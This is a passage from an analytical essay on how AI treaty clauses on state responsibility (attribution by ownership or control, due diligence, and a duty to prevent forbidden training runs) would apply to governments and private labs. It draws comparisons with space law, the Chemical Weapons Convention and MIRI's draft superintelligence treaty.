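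Private space companies have grown under broad state responsibility, and governments haven't shut them down or taken them over. The government in the invented example would have closed its independent AI lab under such a rule. The difference is probably that the expected cost to governments of being responsible for space companies is low. Launches are easy to see, serious damage on the ground is rare, and insurance covers much of the remaining cost. Governments also had nothing to gain from making their space agencies nominally private, since they would still have been responsible on the majority reading.

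This is useful evidence that a broad rule can work alongside private industry. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a forbidden training run is harder to detect than a rocket launch and the sanctions for it could be much heavier. Responsibility seems to make governments cautious about unfamiliar projects even in space. In 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, suggested that worries about how to authorise and supervise new kinds of mission were delaying their approval.

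Companies may also look for a lenient government. *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012) considers whether space companies might behave like shipowners, who often register their ships in countries with cheap, undemanding rules. Article VI should make countries less willing to offer such rules, because they become responsible for the companies they attract. But a small country might accept a remote risk in return for jobs and fees.

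Article VI doesn't stop governments from competing for space companies, as Luxembourg has done openly. *The Role of NewSpace in Furthering Canadian Astronomy* (2019) reports that after the United States gave its citizens the right to own resources from space in 2015, Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 and offered financial incentives to companies that incorporated there. This isn't really a flag of convenience, because clear property rights and subsidies are not the same as lax supervision.

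Other countries can respond to lax supervision without waiting for a breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing* warns that if American licensing became too weak, partner countries would be more willing to impose their own rules on American companies, which need access to foreign markets. AI developers also want foreign customers, and most need imported chips or parts. The threat of losing either might influence a lenient host country more than the prospect of a legal claim. It would have much less influence on a large country whose developers mainly served their own government.

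### Forbidding the act to everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, leaves attribution to the general law of state responsibility. Article I forbids each state to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies anywhere on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. The state must also apply this criminal law to its citizens abroad, and must not permit forbidden activities in any place under its control.

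If a private company secretly made sarin in a country that had passed the necessary laws and enforced them properly, the company's managers would be criminals, but the state would probably not be in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the state had never passed the laws, it would be in breach before anyone made any sarin, and other governments could establish this by reading its legislation. The Biological Weapons Convention goes further by requiring its members to "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden work.

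A government gains little under the Chemical Weapons Convention by selling a chemical factory, since the ban and the duty to enforce it apply to any owner. The sale does reduce one risk, because a state factory that made sarin would put the state directly in breach, while a private one might not. But in Article I, states also promise never to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the convention forbids to a state. A government that supplied a company with ingredients, or warned it about an inspection, could therefore be in breach even if it didn't control the company.

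The word "anyone" would be especially useful in an AI treaty because a complaining state would need to prove only that officials had helped with a forbidden training run. It would not have to prove that the company had broken international law or followed the government's instructions.

The convention also gives international inspectors access to private plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and plants that make more than 200 tonnes are open to routine inspection. These rules depend on the chemical and the quantity, much as a compute threshold depends on the size of a training run. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried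 out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, at any site in another member's territory. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye workshop, arguing that it had not accepted any duty to allow sampling. Challenge inspections are meant to rule out that argument. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

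Members have also weakened the inspections through their own laws. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and doesn't allow samples to leave the country for analysis. A rival could demand the same exception for AI data centres. Rules for companies also can't stop a government that breaks the ban itself, as Syria did when its armed forces used chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013.

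### A ban on superintelligence, public or private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with similar language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under Article I of the draft, each party commits not to develop it and "prohibits and prevents all such development" within its borders and jurisdiction.

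Article IV applies the same approach to training. A party may not carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. Each party also has 120 days to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into a facility it has declared to an international technical body. A cluster counts as sizeable if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

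None of these rules requires anyone to find out who owns a company. A government that sold its lab the day before a forbidden run would still have permitted the run or failed to prevent it.

The outcome is less certain if the government honestly tried to prevent the development. Taken literally, a promise to prevent all development is an obligation of result, so the government would be in breach despite its efforts. The commentary supports this reading, because Scher and colleagues insist that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. But the International Court of Justice treated the promise to prevent genocide in the Genocide Convention as a duty to make every reasonable effort, and a government whose inspectors had been fooled would surely cite that ruling. If the drafters want an obligation of result, they should say so explicitly.

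The draft's enforcement provisions make this distinction less important. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the parties may act against any state or other actor if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. They can begin with sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out a cyber or military attack on the facility, even if it is a privately owned data centre.

This means a government gains nothing by distancing itself from a developer in name only, but also that a country could be bombed because of a company it was trying to stop. The draft offers some protection. A party that discovers a forbidden run must halt it and report it to the technical body, which gives an honest government a way to show good faith. A party also has five days to answer another party's inquiry about its compliance, though in a crisis that might not be enough time to find out what a large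 company had been doing.

The draft may be hardest to apply to the countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of the executive council, which would approve challenge inspections and decide by consensus, so either government could apparently block a decision about its own developers. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and the threat of acting alone, much as it would without a treaty.

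The draft is much tougher on lenient jurisdictions than space law is. It would deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries outside the agreement, so a developer would gain little by moving to one. This depends on chip production staying concentrated in a few places and on the United States and China agreeing on who may buy chips, although American export controls on chips currently target China. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

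### A defence for governments that took care

A government that fails to meet an obligation of result is responsible however careful it was, while under an ordinary due diligence obligation, other countries have to prove it was careless. Hathaway and colleagues propose a defence that falls between the two. They argue that the duty to "ensure respect" for the laws of war under the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for violations by armed groups it works with, even if it doesn't control them closely enough for the violations to be attributed to it. The state would have a defence if it had exercised due diligence to prevent violations that went beyond what it had authorised.

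An AI treaty could make a state responsible for every forbidden run on its territory unless the state showed that it had properly supervised the company that carried it out. Proper supervision would then be a defence, which the accused normally has to prove, so the state would lose if the evidence were unclear.

In the invented example, the burden of proof could decide whether the government orders the run. Suppose again that a forbidden run is worth 60 to the government, which spends 2 on sham inspections and loses 100 if held responsible. There is a 20% chance that the evidence exposes the sham, a 20% chance that it makes the inspections look genuine, and a 60% chance that it is inconclusive. If other countries have to prove neglect, the government is held responsible 20% of the time and expects to gain 38. If the government has to prove that it took care, it is held responsible 80% of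 the time and expects to lose 22, so it won't order the run. This still assumes that other countries discover the run.

The defence would also give an honest government good reason to keep detailed logs and let foreign inspectors read them. Messages from a lab's safety engineers, which the government might otherwise fear as evidence of control, would be among its best evidence of diligence. But it would still be held responsible for some breaches it had done its best to prevent, because it could not always prove that it had supervised the lab well.

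Drafters would need to decide whether the due diligence defence covered state labs. In the invented example, where it covered only private labs, a nominally private lab was worth 7 to the government and a state lab 5. If it covered both, the state lab would be worth 8 after subtracting 2 for supervision, as for the private lab. The nominally private lab would still be worth 7, so the government would no longer have a reason to disguise its lab.

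Other countries might find that hard to accept, because the general law holds a state responsible for its own laboratories even when the staff disobey orders. They could deny the defence to any lab that officials actually ran, whoever owned it, but someone would again have to prove who ran the lab.

### Presuming that the largest runs belong to the state

A treaty could also reverse the burden of proof on attribution by creating a *rebuttable presumption*. Any training run above a certain size would count as the conduct of the state where it takes place, unless that state proves that the company acted without its instructions, direction or control.

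This presumption differs from a due diligence defence in what the government has to prove. A government could defeat the presumption without having any inspectors, as long as it showed that the company acted alone. Having excellent inspectors would not be enough if the government couldn't show that nobody in the ministry had encouraged the run. A treaty with this presumption would therefore still need a separate duty to supervise, because otherwise neglectful governments could escape responsibility.

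The general law contains no such presumption. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself shift the burden of proof. Some tribunals have made presumptions based on ownership. In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), for example, an investment tribunal said that a state's ownership or control of a company raises a rebuttable presumption that the company is a state entity. In an AI treaty, a presumption based on ownership would encourage governments to sell their shares, but one based on computing power would not, because a sale doesn't change how much computing power a training run uses.

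Article II of the MIRI draft contains a different presumption, that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A complaining state therefore does not have to prove what the developer intended, but the presumption does not address whether the developer acted for its government.

A presumption of attribution would help most when only the government has the relevant documents. If the burden of proof had been on Serbia in the Bosnian case, keeping records secret would have counted against it. A government accused over a training run would have to choose between opening its files and accepting responsibility. Some would accept responsibility to protect genuine secrets unrelated to the run.

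A government would also find it hard to prove that it had no part in a forbidden run. In the invented example, an independent lab is worth 4 to the government and has a 20% chance of carrying out such a run. If the government failed to prove its innocence after one forbidden run in ten, its average loss would be 2, so the lab would still be worth keeping. If it failed after one in four, its average loss would be 5, and the government would do better to close the lab. The treaty should therefore specify what evidence is enough to prove innocence. For example, it could accept that a company acted alone if the government had registered the data centre, given inspectors full access and halted the run as soon as it found out.

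The training size at which the presumption starts would determine how many companies it covers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposals for regulating training that begin anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, while MIRI puts the number above 10²⁵ at about 30. With a low threshold, governments would have to account for start-ups and university groups they had barely heard of. A high threshold would be fairer, but it would miss the smaller projects that are easiest to hide. The treaty would also need to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and to count connected runs together so that a company couldn't stay below it by splitting up its training.

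### A convention that still separates public from private

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen.

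This determines which duties apply, not whose conduct counts as the state's, so it is not a special rule of attribution in Milanovic's sense. It can still influence how governments organise their work. A welfare agency that uses an algorithm to detect fraud has to follow the full set of rules, even if it hires a company to run the algorithm, because the company is working on the agency's behalf. But if the government leaves the whole service to the market, it may be able to choose a lighter approach. That gives it a small reason to do so, though the cost and quality of the service would surely matter more.

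The distinction between public and private actors was politically useful because some governments would not accept the same duties for companies as for public bodies. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. China took no part in the negotiations.

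The convention would in any case have little effect on a secret training run. It doesn't cover national defence, doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use.

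## Attribution and due diligence compared on four cases

The easiest way to compare these clauses is to apply them to the same facts. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that may go into a single training run, and its drafters are choosing between four designs:

- *attribution by ownership*, which forbids states to exceed the limit and counts a company's run as the state's if the state owns more than half of the company;
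- *attribution by control*, which contains the same ban but counts a company's run as the state's only if officials instructed, directed or controlled it, as under Article 8;
- *due diligence alone*, which requires each state to take reasonable measures against runs above the limit on its territory, whoever carries them out;
- *a state ban joined to a duty to prevent*, which forbids the state to exceed the limit and also forbids it to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so.

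The combined design follows the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. Unless stated otherwise, its duty to prevent requires reasonable effort, not success. Every design treats state laboratories as part of the state.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four hypothetical developers. No court has decided cases like these.

| Is the government in breach? | Ownership | Control | Due diligence alone | State ban and duty to prevent |
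|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory overruns the limit by accident | Yes | Yes | Only if it was careless | Yes |
| Company 49% owned by a state fund breaks the limit after informal encouragement | No | Only if officials in effect authorised the run | Yes, if officials knew | Yes, if officials knew |
| Private lab with classified contracts defies its government | No | No | Only if supervision was poor | Only if supervision was poor |
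| Private company's subsidiary breaks the limit in a country outside the treaty | No | Only if officials directed the run | Only if the duty extends abroad | Only if officials directed the run or the duty extends abroad |

### A state laboratory that miscounts

A defence ministry's laboratory plans a training run just below the limit, miscounts and finishes slightly above it. This mistake would be easy to make. The MIRI draft, for example, also counts large searches for the best training settings as training runs, so a lab that left them out of its total could exceed the limit without realising.

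The state is in breach under both attribution designs and under the combined design. A complaining country has to prove only that the laboratory belongs to the state and that the run was too large. The ban doesn't mention intent, so the mistake doesn't excuse the state.

Under due diligence alone, the complainant also has to prove carelessness. The laboratory's staff are part of the state, so their carelessness counts as the state's. But if the laboratory had tested its counting software regularly and the software still failed, the state would probably not be in breach.

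A government could protect itself by turning the laboratory into a company. Under the ownership design, it would have to sell just over half of the shares. Under the control design, it would have to stop directing individual runs, and under the combined design it would then be responsible only for supervising the company properly. Under due diligence alone, it would have no reason to reorganise. In practice, few governments would reorganise a defence laboratory over a counting error when they could plan smaller runs.

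Drafters can also treat small accidents leniently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but their scientists couldn't predict the size of an explosion exactly. Two years later President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* that the two sides had discussed not counting one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The final understanding, reproduced in FAS's *TTBT*, kept these terms.

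The Americans still planned tests of up to the full 150 kilotons, and Scowcroft told their ambassador not to say how large a "slight" breach could be. An AI treaty could be stricter, because a lab can count operations during a run and stop before exceeding the limit, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion. The International Law Commission notes that states may agree on special consequences for a particular breach, so a treaty might require a lab to delete the model and show inspectors its records after a small overrun.

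### A minority stake and a quiet word

A state fund owns 49% of an AI company. At a private dinner, a deputy minister tells the chief executive that the country badly needs a model as good as its rival's, and that nobody will look too closely at how the company gets one. The company then trains a forbidden model.

Under the ownership design the state is not in breach, even if a recording of the dinner becomes public. The treaty could set a lower threshold. The United Nations trade body UNCTAD, whose definition the Berne Union quotes, counts a company as state-owned if the government has a controlling interest, which may be only a "significant minority". On that definition the state would probably be in breach. The complainant would need the share register and some evidence that the fund's 49% gave it control, which would be fairly easy to show if thousands of small investors held the rest.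 The government could respond by dividing the stake among several provincial funds.

Under the control design, attribution depends on what the minister said. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 8, conduct that a state in fact authorised is attributable to it, even if private individuals carried it out. A promise not to look too closely is arguably an authorisation, but a court would want to know the exact words and whether the company relied on them. To prove this, the complainant would need a witness or an intercepted conversation. The government could therefore try to avoid attribution by telling its officials to put nothing in writing, without restructuring the company.

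The minister's words are much more damaging under due diligence alone. They show that the government knew about the danger and chose not to act, so the complainant doesn't have to prove that the company was following instructions. Even without a witness, the complainant could point to a large data centre that nobody had inspected. Selling the fund's shares wouldn't help the government, which would do better to stage some inspections.

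The same evidence would show that the government had permitted the run, in breach of the combined design. If the complainant could also prove that the government had authorised it, the state itself would have broken the ban. Drafters could give both breaches the same consequences, so that the government would gain nothing by using the company.

### A contractor that disobeys

A private lab does secret work for its country's intelligence services. The government refuses it permission for a run above the limit, but the lab starts one anyway in a separate data centre and gives inspectors false records.

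The state has no shares in the lab, so it isn't in breach under the ownership design and has nothing to restructure. It isn't in breach under the control design either, because officials directed only the secret work. But the state might find this hard to prove. A rival government would know that the lab had security-cleared staff and a large secret budget, and the state couldn't publish the contracts to show that they didn't cover the run.

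Secret cooperation can be close without giving officials control over training, though outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Officials learn a lot about an existing model from such tests, but the tests don't let them decide what the company trains next.

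The complainant has the burden of proof, so the government would probably win in court. It might still face sanctions from rivals who didn't believe it. To avoid suspicion, it could move the secret work to a state laboratory or a separate company. It would then have fewer people at the original lab who might notice a forbidden run.

Under due diligence alone, the complainant must prove that the government supervised the lab badly. The secret contracts make this easier to prove, because a court would expect more from a government whose officials visited every week. The duty to prevent gives the same result if it requires only reasonable effort. Either design encourages the government to inspect the whole company, including the parts that do no secret work.

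If the duty to prevent were an obligation of result, the complainant would need to prove only that the run took place. The government might respond by stationing inspectors permanently in every large data centre, which would be useful. It might also take over the lab or stop licensing private labs.

### Forbidden work outside the treaty

A private company in a member country sets up a subsidiary in a country that hasn't joined the treaty, and the subsidiary trains a forbidden model there. The host country isn't in breach under any of the designs, because the treaty doesn't bind it. Whether the company's home country is in breach depends on how far the treaty extends.

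The attribution designs have one advantage here. If officials in the home country ordered the run, it would be an act of their state wherever the data centre was. But the complainant would have to prove the order, and the government could avoid giving one by leaving decisions to the subsidiary's managers. The ownership design doesn't apply to a private company. If the state owned the parent, the design would cover the subsidiary only if the treaty counted shares held through a chain of companies, and the parent might respond by selling 51% of the subsidiary to a local partner.

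A duty to supervise only what happens on a state's own territory would not cover the run. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same problem. In *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Gestri (1991) pointed out that the draft required states to apply their criminal law to citizens anywhere, but to companies only in places under the state's jurisdiction or control. A company could therefore do forbidden work in a country outside the convention. Gestri thought this was a realistic danger, because companies controlled by Westerners had reportedly sold Iraq large quantities of material for chemical weapons from developing countries, particularly India.

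A government can fairly easily regulate a company's foreign branch, which is legally part of the company at home. A subsidiary is a separate company and normally has the nationality of the country where it was set up. A company could therefore escape a rule on branches by turning its branch into a subsidiary, and a government that wanted the model might encourage this.

The United States has often tried to regulate American companies' foreign subsidiaries anyway. In the 1960s it ordered the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying truck trailers to China. A French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract, and the United States dropped the matter. In 1982 the United States forbade these foreign subsidiaries to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but Britain and France prohibited companies from obeying. Gestri doubted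 that countries that had resisted such orders would write similar powers into the chemical weapons treaty.

An AI treaty might avoid some of this resistance by regulating what the parent does at home. The home government could forbid the parent from sending money, chips, model weights or engineers to a project that would break the limit. A complainant would then only have to prove that the government had failed to enforce the rule. The subsidiary could still hire local staff and rent chips already abroad, so the rule would work best if most chip-producing countries joined.

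Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China sign an agreement but that some countries with weaker AI industries stay out. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so an experienced company could help one of those countries catch up before diplomats had settled who was responsible for the company's subsidiary.

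### Countries with private labs and countries with state labs

Narrow attribution can be unfair to countries whose labs have close ties to the state. Suppose one country has five independent labs and another has five state-owned ones. In the earlier invented example, an independent lab had a 20% chance of carrying out a forbidden run and a state-owned lab had a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the first country has about a 67% chance of at least one forbidden run, and the second has about a 23% chance. Yet under the ownership design, only the second country is responsible for any forbidden run by its labs, even though its labs are safer.

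The figures are invented, but the Soviet Union raised a similar objection during the chemical weapons talks. In April 1984 the United States proposed that countries open their government facilities to inspectors at short notice, with no right to refuse. Governments could refuse inspections of other facilities, because the United States had drafted the proposal with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches in mind.

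A Soviet government pamphlet from that year, Marxists Internet Archive's *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, called this unacceptable because socialist states owned all their factories of this kind, while most American ones were private. The pamphlet is propaganda and accuses the United States of trying to wreck the talks, but the complaint was reasonable. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the Americans changed their proposal in 1986 to cover any facility that supplied goods or services to a government, so that it would not discriminate against countries with little private industry. The Soviet Union still wanted to include all private plants, even those that American multinationals owned abroad. The final convention opened private plants to inspection.

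An attribution rule based on ownership would divide countries much as that dispute over inspections did. China would have particular reason to object. Baetens (2021) reports that state-owned enterprises' share of the world's 500 largest companies rose from 9% in 2005 to 23% in 2014, largely because of the growth of Chinese firms. Even if most of China's leading AI labs are private, its government might not want to accept a rule that other negotiators could later apply to banks or oil companies.

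The American position is also harder to defend than it was in 1984, because the government has been discussing taking stakes in American AI companies. If a treaty used the 1986 wording for attribution, the United States would be responsible for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had Defense Department contracts in 2025.

The control design creates a different imbalance, because a complaint against China would probably be harder to prove than one against the United States. Lawsuits, congressional hearings and journalists regularly reveal what American officials have said to companies, but outsiders find it much harder to learn what Chinese officials have said. This could make the design attractive to China and unattractive to the United States, although secrecy rules would also hide the most sensitive American projects.

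Due diligence alone treats state and private labs more equally, but it favours governments that document their controls better than they enforce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI proposal, Scher (2025) imagined China announcing that it had told its citizens to hand in their AI chips. The United States wouldn't know whether they had done so, and China would have the same doubts about American promises. Scher suggested international checks on each country's law enforcement but thought they would be hard to carry out.

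Some smaller countries would have different concerns. A low ownership threshold could make Gulf states responsible for foreign labs in which their sovereign wealth funds had invested. The Commission accepts that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, so a lab's home country might also be responsible. A duty to prevent would mainly burden countries that host large data centres, including some with few AI specialists of their own.

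### Companies that a government can't fully command

Broad attribution has the opposite problem, because it can make a government responsible for companies it doesn't run. Arms control offers little experience of this. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for the US Congress, observed that earlier arms control treaties had seldom affected private industry directly. Scher also notes that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI.

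Governments may not yet have the institutions to supervise these companies. The Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while powerful agencies lack the expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models, but its agreements with the companies are voluntary and it can't stop a release. Many Chinese agencies have an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

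This is a good reason to give governments time to prepare, but it doesn't show that they could never control their companies. Countries often pass new laws to carry out treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States did so for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and amended the Clean Air Act after joining the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The government could presumably stop a training run too, if it knew about the run and had the necessary legal power.

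The difficulty is greatest when a company hides its work, as the lab with classified contracts did. It would be reasonable to expect the government to look for a hidden training run, but harsh to hold it responsible for the run if a competent search had failed. The objection is therefore strong against an obligation of result but fairly weak against a duty to make an effort.

Governments wouldn't need to own their labs to meet such a duty. The MIRI draft lets large data centres stay in private hands as long as inspectors can monitor them. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the US government did have to take private chips, it could do so under its constitutional power and compensate the owners.

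Political pressure may limit a government's control more than the law does. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing an AI agreement, whatever its purpose. They would probably also lobby against strict inspections. Other countries would have little reason to excuse a government that had the power to stop a company but gave in to its lobbyists.

### What governments might accept

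Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have taken a public position on attribution for AI companies. Some American commentators doubt that the two should be negotiating limits. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that US-China talks should not aim at a binding treaty, or even at shared norms. It proposes that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each country acting in its own interest. It contrasts this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The Asia Society expects a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years.

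If the two governments negotiated a limit, they would probably accept a duty to restrain companies more readily than responsibility for everything the companies do. After the leaders' summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". In pursuing that aim, both governments would be supervising private conduct, so each could promise to police its own companies without admitting that it controlled them.

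Finke's work also suggests that governments would resist very broad responsibility. It ranks the properties that signatories would want in the conditions for relaxing an AI limit, and puts preserving sovereignty above ease of verification. Governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, especially if they can't shut down each other's data centres and comply mainly to protect their reputations. The ranking isn't about attribution, but a government that could be in breach whatever it did would probably feel it had too little freedom.

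Such a government might also leave the agreement. Finke recommends letting parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Withdrawal wouldn't normally cancel responsibility for an earlier breach, but it would make later training runs legal. A government blamed for one company's secret run might then let all its companies train larger models.

The ownership design is therefore unlikely to suit both countries. They could probably accept attribution by control, since it is close to existing law, but it would do little about the encouraged company or the disobedient contractor. Due diligence alone might also be acceptable, because it asks for little beyond competent regulation. But it does not clearly ban the state's own runs, so even a state laboratory's overrun could lead to a long argument about how careful the staff had been.

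The combined design looks like the most promising compromise if the duty to prevent requires only reasonable effort. It forbids the state's own runs, applies to companies whoever owns them, and resembles the arrangement that both countries accepted for chemical weapons. An obligation of result would be much harder to negotiate, but governments might accept it first for a short list of very large data centres, where inspectors could watch every run, and keep a duty of reasonable effort for smaller sites.
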